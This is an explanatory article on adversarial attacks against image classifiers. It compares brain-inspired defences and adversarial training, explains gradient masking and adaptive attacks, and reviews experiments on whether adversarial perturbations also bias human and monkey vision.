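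Dapello and colleagues found that adversarial training keeps the responses to slightly altered versions of an image close together from layer to layer, while VOneNets let them spread out. The noise also has a drawback, because it blurs differences between objects as well as those between clean and attacked images. Much of the 2021 analysis limited the attacks to changes of 1/255 (one grey level) and 1/1020 (a quarter of a grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record).

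Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the cortical front end against full-strength attacks. They report that when it compared favourably with adversarial training in 2020, the attacks were one-sixteenth as strong as the standard. They used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and ran their own 20-step gradient attack and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table shows accuracy for their main designs, all small convolutional networks.

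| First stage of the network | No attack | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical filters, cortical noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Cortical filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, cortical noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelet filters, uniform noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the lower of the two accuracies under attack is the better measure of robustness. It is 26.2% for the adversarially trained network and 9.5% for the cortical front end, slightly below the 10% that would come from giving every image the same answer. An ordinary network without a defence scores 0%, so the front end adds only a little robustness.

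According to the 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, removing any one component in the original tests left a network that was still more robust than an ordinary one. In Su and Kempe's tests, however, removing the noise or replacing the filters eliminated almost all the robustness to the gradient attack, perhaps because their attack was stronger.

Su and Kempe also found that simpler noise did not work with the cortical filters and concluded that the biological form of the noise was necessary, but the simpler noise was also weaker. With their settings, a unit whose response is 1 receives cortical noise with a standard deviation of about 1.85, compared with 1 or at most 0.35 in the simplified versions. In the 2021 study, plain noise with the same overall strength as the cortical noise worked about as well, so the amount of noise may matter more than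 its biological form.

The wavelet network in the table uses filters derived from mathematics instead of measurements from monkeys. Wavelets are short wave-like patterns that resemble Gabor filters. This network resisted the attacks much better than the cortical one but was less accurate on clean images. The gradient attack was fairly short, so a longer one could lower the network's 24.8% accuracy under attack. The result suggests that most of the benefit comes from combining wave-like filters with noise, and a designer could choose both without studying the brain.

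Other researchers train a network to match recordings from the brain instead of fixing its first layers. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes two such projects. In one, matching mouse visual cortex made networks more robust, and in the other, training on macaque recordings helped with common corruptions. The study itself found that more robust networks resemble the macaque's primary visual cortex more closely, but it did not establish whether the resemblance causes the robustness.

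*Monkey upload* argues that the primary visual cortex is a poor model to copy on its own because it responds to the slightest changes in an image, so the project aligns networks with several visual areas. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) instead adds the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex. It mainly targets common corruptions, so any gains would not necessarily carry over to attacks.

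### A model of mouse cortex that reads digits

Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, copied the cortex in much more detail and tested the result on MNIST. Their model simulates 51,978 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse, with connections based on anatomical data. The neurons send brief pulses, as real ones do, and come in 111 types fitted to laboratory recordings. The researchers assigned a group of 30 neurons to each digit, and the model's answer was the digit whose group sent the most pulses.

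Before training, the model performed close to chance on five tasks, including reading digits. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the strength of its connections, without adding or removing any, and it read 92.1% of the digits correctly. That is less than the 96.9% that Schott and colleagues measured for finding the nearest training image, but the model also handled the other four tasks with the same connections.

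The model handled noise it had not been trained on much better than convolutional networks did, both in the images and inside the network. Chen and colleagues attribute this to two properties it shares with the brain. It gives little weight to fine differences that noise easily disturbs, and it carries information in patterns of activity that differ from the largest patterns of noise.

This noise was random. An attacker can instead choose a change that affects exactly the patterns that identify the digit, and neither property guarantees resistance to such a change.

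### Feedback under attack

A predictive coding network is based on another idea about the brain. Its higher layers predict the activity of lower ones, the lower layers send back the prediction errors, and the cycle repeats. In principle, this could remove an attacker's pattern that does not fit the predicted object. But if the attack changes the first prediction, later ones could reinforce the mistake.

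The feedback loop also does not prevent an attacker from finding a gradient. A network that runs the same layers five times is equivalent to one with five copies of those layers, so an attacker can calculate each pixel's effect through all five. If the attack covers only the first pass, feedback will appear to help more than it does.

The closest thing to a test on digits is Golan and colleagues' synthesised images, in which a predictive coding network detected digits that people did not see. The images had no norm bound, so the network's results on them are not a measure of accuracy under attack.

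### Hidden gradients and randomness

Defences often look stronger than they are because the attack used to test them cannot find a useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking. The classifier still makes mistakes on images close to the original, but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three causes: missing or incorrect gradients, gradients that depend on chance, and gradients too small or too large to use.

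Rounding is an example of the first. Changing a pixel from 0.2 to 0.3 has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that relies on it can't begin. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that attackers can get past such steps by using a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. Schott and colleagues similarly treated the rounding step as if it passed changes through unaltered.

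Gradients can also vanish in the computer's arithmetic. If a network chooses between two answers whose scores differ by 110, the losing answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. That is too small for standard 32-bit numbers, so the computer stores 0 and the gradient vanishes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this problem in networks that read marks on ballots. The networks looked robust until the researchers changed the error measure used in the attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking even in networks with no rounding or similar steps, so a designer cannot rule it out by checking that every layer has a gradient.

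Random units hide the gradient in a different way, because each calculation of it gives a different result. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who knows every weight can lower the score of a 3 from 20 to −58.4 by changing each pixel by 0.1. Suppose random units add an error to each estimated weight, with a standard deviation five times the size of the weight. The attacker then picks the right direction for only 58% of pixels, and the score falls only to about 8, which doesn't change the answer.

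Averaging 100 estimates cuts the error to a tenth, so the attacker gets 98% of the directions right and lowers the score by about 75. The classifier was as vulnerable as before, but the single-estimate attack did not reveal this. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found a similar effect in a real defence on CIFAR-10. The defence's accuracy stayed at about 40% or more when the attacker prepared for one draw of the noise, but fell to 0% when the attacker prepared for many.

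Some warning signs are easy to check. Attacks with many steps should work better than one-step attacks, and attacks that use gradients should work better than those that do not. Schott and colleagues' results clearly violate the second expectation. Under the ℓ2 bound, ordinary gradient attacks left the adversarially trained network at least 88% accurate, but an attack that used only the network's final answers lowered this to 37%. Su and Kempe's results are also suspicious because AutoAttack did less damage to the cortical network than a simple 20-step attack, when it should have done at least as much.

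An adaptive attack corrects these problems one at a time. The attacker replaces steps that hide the gradient, averages over the randomness, chooses an error measure that still changes when the classifier is very confident, and adds attacks that need no gradient.

### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes an ensemble inspired by the eye, which makes small involuntary jumps called microsaccades and sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. The brain therefore receives a stream of slightly different views, some sharper than others, while a standard network receives one fixed image.

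Their classifier imitates this by making copies of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarging the smaller ones to the original size, and stacking them all. Each copy has its own random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. The network classifies all the copies together.

The second part of the design comes from an observation about attacked networks, not from biology. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. They therefore attached a classifier to each of many layers and combined the predictions with a rule they called CrossMax. The table shows invented scores from three layers, the first of which an attacker has fooled.

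| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The average gives "car" because one layer's extreme score outweighs the other two. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, then subtracts the highest remaining value in each column from that column. Finally, it takes the median of each column, or in some versions another middle-ranking value, which here gives "dog". An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once.

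Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the ensemble, with no adversarial training, had an accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, against AutoAttack at 8/255. This would have put it among the best existing defences. Attacks on the ensemble also produced recognisable features of the target object instead of apparent static, which the two researchers took as a sign of real robustness.

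The first attempt to break the defence contained an error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original photograph. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, well over half the brightness range, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the error in the attackers' code. The attackers acknowledged the error.

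The corrected attack still broke most of the defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the ensemble with its developers' public code and tested the attacks on 100 photographs from each set. From the fourth row on, each attack adds an improvement to the one in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
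|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, different error measure and other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while preparing the attack. CrossMax passes on one layer's score for each category, and that layer can change at every step, so the gradient keeps changing direction. An average gives the attacker steady information about all the layers, and many images that fool the averaging version also fool the original.

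Two existing checks could have revealed the problem earlier. In the first, a plot of the network's error around an image was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when the randomness was removed. In the second, Zhang and colleagues altered the network so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the bound. The original attack found only 60% of these neighbours, so its failures could not count as evidence of robustness.

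Fort replied that a stronger version, which combined all 54 layers of the network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against his own adaptive attack. He called this figure preliminary. Even if it holds, it is less than half the original 48%.

The re-evaluation is also evidence against the idea that human-like features indicate robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the changes their attack made were easy to interpret, yet the ensemble misclassified most of the photographs.

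### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is not based on human vision, but its results have held up much better. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained networks on attacks with many small steps and reported 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. A year later, after other researchers had tried stronger attacks under the same ℓ∞ bound, the MNIST figure was still 88.8%. By 2024, larger networks and more training data had raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 74% in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, compared with 11% for the multi-resolution ensemble at the same bound.

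Zhang and colleagues recognise only two other approaches that work, certification and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images, then combines its outputs for perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new image. This gives a statistical guarantee that holds with high probability. VOneNets also use random noise, but the guarantee from randomised smoothing does not depend on how closely the noise resembles that of nerve cells.

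The adversarially trained digit network resisted changes of 0.3 to every pixel, but it failed on every image when the attacker could change 12 pixels freely. Analysis by synthesis, the human-inspired classifier, still classified about four-fifths of those images correctly. It has an advantage on small images of simple shapes when the attacker might use any of several bounds, but nobody has shown a similar advantage on photographs.

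Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined their multi-resolution ensemble with light adversarial training, which they reported raised its accuracy against AutoAttack to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. They did not release these models or their training code, so Zhang and colleagues could not re-evaluate them. AutoAttack had overestimated the plain ensemble's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by about 50 percentage points, so the combined version must be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone can say what the multi-resolution design adds.

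## Whether adversarial images also mislead people

Attackers broke the multi-resolution ensemble by studying its design and adapting their gradients to it. Nobody has been able to attack human vision this way, so the belief that people are robust is based on weaker tests than those used on machines. Often someone just looks at an attacked photograph, sees the same object as before, and concludes that people are immune.

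That conclusion also depends on what counts as a mistake. If the correct label for an altered image is whatever most people call it, people as a group can never be wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) instead counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. This assumes that the picture still shows the same thing, which is doubtful after a large change, as the hand-edited digits showed.

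### Brief displays and small biases

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack on ten networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never seen. They placed a simulated retina in front of each network. It blurs the outer parts of an image, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, so the attack could not rely on detail that people cannot see.

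The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. They chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 grey levels, which is visible. As a control, participants also saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object. On two networks that had not been used to design the attack, the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

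People made more mistakes with the attack than with the upside-down control. Accuracy was lower under attack in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one person tested on one pair of categories. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analysed what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and reported an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

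The attack made the photographs harder to see and also biased participants towards the category it targeted. On some trials neither answer was correct, for example when participants had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. On these trials they chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of categories, although the bias was significant only in their faster answers.

Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, and offer two explanations. Feedback within the brain may make people robust once it has time to work. Alternatively, people may remain highly vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers cannot find using networks without feedback. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would give designers something to copy.

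Unlimited time does not fully remove the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people take as long as they liked to classify adversarial images of cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control images. They concede that the perturbation may simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit and much smaller changes of 2 to 16 grey levels. In one experiment, about 390 people saw pairs such as two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they judged which picture was more like a cat, and in others which was more like a truck. The pictures were the same for both questions, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture could not produce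 the predicted answers to both.

People chose the predicted picture about 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. With changes of only two grey levels, they chose it 52% of the time, still reliably above chance. A network that had not been used to design the attack made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were guesses, the 52% result means it determined about 4% of people's answers, and the 85.3% result means it determined about 71% of the network's.

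People can show this bias and still identify the image correctly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single altered photograph and asked what it was, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels. People evidently register some of the same faint evidence as networks but give it little weight when the object is clear. A designer would want the same balance. The experiments do not show how the brain achieves it, but they offer a clue about which evidence people register. Attacks designed on self-attention networks, whose perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, influenced people more strongly than attacks designed on convolutional networks.

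### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested instead whether people can tell what a machine mistook an image for. Participants learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and in most of the eight experiments they had to guess those answers. About 200 people took part in each experiment, except one that had 400.

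In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed participants 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had altered until a LeNet network misread them. For each image, participants chose which of the other nine digits the network had misread it as. 89% of participants chose the network's answer more often than chance, and for 73% of the images, participants as a group did so too. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, including adversarial ones.

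In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected that the number of people who beat chance does not show how often people agree with the machine. The table compares that number with the average agreement in six of the experiments.

| Images | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
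| Patterns, 2 labels to choose from | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3-D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both figures for digits can be correct. Someone who guesses among nine labels for 100 digits will match the machine about 11 times, and nearly half of such guessers will beat chance by luck, with 12 or more matches. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each digit, they would typically match it 16 times, and about 89% of them would match it at least 12 times. A weak but widespread tendency to agree with the machine would therefore produce the high percentage of participants above chance.

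Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to examine this tendency. A network confidently labels one pattern with a bright orange curve "volcano". People often choose "volcano" too if the other labels are random, but this preference should disappear if the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share the orange curve. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 50% of the time when the alternatives were random but 28.5% of the time when they were similar, where chance was 25%. The patterns' features helped people narrow the choice but did not identify a single object for them, as they did for the network.

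Another of their experiments used meaningless patterns that a network trained on MNIST classifies as digits with high confidence. People agreed with the network at chance level for patterns resembling static and only slightly above chance for more regular ones. This fits Golan and colleagues' finding that people usually see no digit in images synthesised to make two discriminative digit networks disagree.

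Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that people distinguish between what an image looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to choose a label either way. In one experiment they asked people what each pattern was, still with 48 labels to choose from, and average agreement with the machine remained about 10%. The disagreement is therefore more about how much can be inferred from above-chance agreement between people and machines than about whether it exists.

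The digit experiment reveals little about robustness. Its instructions ruled out the original digit, so it measured participants' second choice. They could see a clear 4 and still answer "9" because the extra ink made it look slightly more like a 9 than a 2. The result suggests that the attack added some evidence that people can see, but a robust reader could also see that evidence and still answer "4".

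### Attacks designed on robust networks

The perturbations in these experiments mostly came from standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also designed attacks on adversarially trained networks, and these affected people far more. The 119 participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect. No noise pattern followed the photograph, so the brain could keep processing it afterwards.

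Gaziv and colleagues limited the attacks to an ℓ2 size of 30. Their photographs contain 150,528 values, three for each pixel, so spreading this change evenly would alter each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is about 20 of the 255 grey levels. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people report.

At this size, attacks designed on a standard network had almost no effect on people. With attacks designed on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect. Results were similar for displays of 100 to 800 milliseconds,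 so short viewing times don't explain them.

To compare people with machines, Gaziv and colleagues gave the attacked images to a second robust network with the same design but different starting weights. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. By this measure, people are more robust than an adversarially trained network, but the difference is one of degree.

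It is less clear that people made mistakes. If an attack turns a picture of a dog into a recognisable frog, the right answer has changed, as it did when Tramèr and colleagues turned an 8 into a 3. On this reading, the experiment shows how close pictures of different animals can be to each other, and how well robust networks can find the small changes that turn one into another. It still undermines the assumption that people give the same answer for every image within a small distance of a photograph.

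Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem when they estimated that people would label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 images that had fooled the best network. On average, their labels matched the original ones for about 64% of these attacked images, 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions. The 90% estimate assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked. The raters also saw the clean versions second, so familiarity may have widened the gap.

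Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four answers from the three people and GPT-4 were right, or if one person was right and confident. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%, and people's estimated accuracy to 96.5%. Much of people's apparent weakness on this benchmark may therefore come from labels that no longer fitted the images after the attack.

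However, every perturbation was designed to fool the network, so the 96.5% figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them, as Bartoldson and colleagues note.

If robust networks can find changes that people respond to, they might also draw the boundaries between categories where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 images on which two of four adversarially trained networks disagreed. A generative network produced the images, which helped avoid the meaningless patterns seen in the earlier work on digits. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers, with ten people judging each image.

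Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the trials with images designed to make it disagree with another network. Exactly one of the two networks agrees with the person on every trial, so the average over all four has to be about 50% and is not evidence that the networks match people poorly. None of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

The results for 17 other robust networks are better evidence, because those networks weren't used to make the images. Their answers matched people's on 67.3% of trials on average, while people's answers matched one another's on 81.3%. The networks share some but not all of people's boundaries. An attack that works on people because of the boundaries they share with the networks will miss any weakness in the ones they don't.

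### Attacks on single recording sites in the brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tried to attack the visual system more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that identifies objects. They treat this area as roughly equivalent to the layer just before a network's output layer.

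The attack took six days. On the first day, Guo and colleagues used a robust network, not yet fitted to the monkey, to design perturbations. They showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds and recorded the responses. They then trained the network to predict those responses and used it to design better perturbations for the next day. This increased the effect of the smallest perturbations 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

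A site's sensitivity was the largest change that the attacks could produce in its response, divided by how much that response normally varies from one photograph to another. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network, which fits the usual view of biological vision, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity is probably higher, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used exact gradients.

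Some of the perturbations had an ℓ2 size of only 1, which is smaller than changing one colour pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). At a size of about 4, perturbed images from the category a site responded to least could excite it as much as images from its preferred category. At 10, they raised its response to 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The perturbed images usually did not resemble the preferred category.

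This seriously challenges the idea that copying the brain's responses would make machines more robust than adversarial training does. However, the finding applies to individual sites, since each perturbation was designed to affect only one. Recognition depends on many sites together, and a change that strongly excites one may hardly affect the others. The monkey only had to keep its gaze still, so nobody knows whether it would have mistaken one object for another. The images were also photographs, so the results don't show how the same area responds to digits.

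### Attacking a brain without its gradients

An attacker can calculate a network's gradients but not a brain's, so the experiments with people used transfer. The researchers designed an attack on a network and hoped it would also work on a person.

A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. In the earlier example with random units, an attack failed because it relied on a poor estimate of the weights, although the classifier was as vulnerable as before. A network that only partly resembles human vision gives a similarly poor estimate of that vision. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. With the same nine categories and size limit, switching from standard to robust networks raised the disruption in people from almost none to about 90%.

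Transfer attacks give only a lower bound on how vulnerable people are. A better model of human vision might reveal smaller changes that mislead them, and Guo and colleagues' attacks improved as their model did. Models fitted to brain scans might help, but *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* gives reason to doubt this.

 

In that 2025 study, the researchers attacked models of human brain activity with targeted noise. They note that its effect on real brain responses is unknown.

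An attacker could also use only people's answers, without a model, just as some attacks on networks use only the network's answers, but this would take many answers. Golan and colleagues' method needs 1,568 evaluations to estimate the effect of every pixel in an MNIST digit. A person who answers every three seconds would need about 78 minutes for a single step, or about 250 hours for one of Gaziv and colleagues' photographs. People also often change their answers to noisy digits, so the attacker would have to repeat many of the measurements.

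Searching over a short description of the image would take less time. Reznik and colleagues describe each image with 130 numbers and try 22 candidates in each of at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. At three seconds per image, answering would take about nine hours. They ran this search on networks, but it needs no gradients, so in principle people could give the answers instead, and several could share the work. Digits might need even fewer numbers, since the analysis-by-synthesis classifier generates them from only eight.

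### What a fair comparison requires

Unequal access is one of several ways a comparison can favour one side. In 2020, Chaz Firestone applied psychology's distinction between competence and performance to such comparisons. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does in a particular test. A person may fail to respond to a perturbation because their eyes cannot resolve it, even if the later stages of their vision would have reacted as a network does. A network may label static "robin" because it has no way to answer "nothing".

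Firestone recommended giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each so that both can demonstrate their abilities. Elsayed and colleagues did the first with a simulated retina, and Zhou and Firestone did the second with a fixed list of labels. Some famous attacks change pixels by less than one grey level, which an ordinary screen cannot display, so people's resistance to them is not evidence of how people recognise objects.

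Limited eyesight cannot explain every difference between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same method produced some patterns on which people agreed with the network and some on which they disagreed, with no sign that only the second kind relied on invisible detail. Networks also fail when an object changes colour or appears in an unusual pose, changes that people see clearly but ignore. If people resist an attack only because their eyes blur it, the blur is the feature for a designer to copy, and an attacker who knows about it can make coarser changes.

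A fair test would therefore show people and machines the same images, at a resolution both can use, and offer them the same possible answers, including "none of these". It would use attacks of comparable strength, some designed for people and some for machines. It would also need a control, such as the upside-down perturbation, to separate the effect of the attack from that of a general loss of image quality. None of these experiments meets all the conditions.

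Similar answers also do not prove that people and networks reach them in the same way, as Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023. They argued that researchers often rank networks as models of vision by how well they predict people's errors or brain activity on a collection of images. Many features vary together in such a collection, so a network can predict people's responses well while using a different feature than people do, as the network that told pets from wild animals by traces of the camera would. They called for experiments that change one feature at a time to test a specific hypothesis, and argued that networks explain few of the findings from such experiments.

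The journal published replies alongside the critique. James DiCarlo and others objected that the critics had no better model to offer, and said that shared benchmarks could expand to include psychological findings. Tal Golan and others replied that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks is a reason to build better ones. Bowers and colleagues responded that networks would have a role in modelling human vision, but continued to dispute how researchers judge the match between the two.

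Adversarial experiments partly answer the critique because they change images deliberately and measure the effect. Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks predicted which changes would alter people's answers, which is harder than predicting answers to a fixed set of photographs. But each perturbation alters thousands of pixels together, so these results do not show which feature changed people's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues found that two very different network designs both produced attacks that biased people, and concluded that a structural similarity to the brain was not the main reason. They suggest that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images, but this shared sensitivity would not imply a shared mechanism.

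### How digits differ from photographs

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs. The digit experiments asked people to guess a machine's answer or to label meaningless patterns, and neither task measures how often an attack designed on a robust network would change how people read a digit. The digits that people misread in earlier experiments had been altered to mislead them, often by hand.

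With only ten possible answers, a person can consider each in turn, which is impossible with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. A small set of answers also makes chance agreement with the machine more common. In Zhou and Firestone's digit experiment, people may sometimes have guessed the machine's answer from the original digit alone, because a 4 resembles a 9 more than it resembles a 2. Such guesses would increase agreement unless the attacker had spread the false answers evenly over the other nine digits. Zhou and Firestone note that the attack changed as many as 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit.

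Fur or grass in a photograph can hide a faint pattern, but any ink added to a digit's empty background is visible. However, a digit has so few parts that a little ink in the right place can supply a missing one. Gaziv and colleagues' limit corresponds to an average change of 0.077 per value. On a 28-by-28 digit, the same average gives an ℓ2 size of 0.077 × 28, or about 2.2. If an attacker put all of this change into the 40 pixels that separate the 3 from the 8 in the earlier example, each would reach a grey level of 2.2/√40, or about 0.34. Some readers would probably see a faint 8, and others a 3 with smudges. A machine can remove such ink by rounding, because MNIST's pixels are nearly black and white, which is not true of photographs.

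People also invented digits to be told apart, and they learn to write them so that others can read them. Dogs and wolves were not shaped to look different to an observer. People may therefore read digits robustly partly because of how digits are designed, and not only because of how human vision works. A classifier that copies human readers would lose the help of that design on images of animals or vehicles.

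Handwritten digits have an advantage as test material because the writer's intention determines the correct label. A digit meant as a 3 is a 3, even if other people read it differently. An experimenter can therefore ask writers what they wrote and count misreadings without relying on a majority vote. But if someone else then alters the image heavily, the writer's intention no longer determines what it shows, and the experimenter has to ask people what they see.
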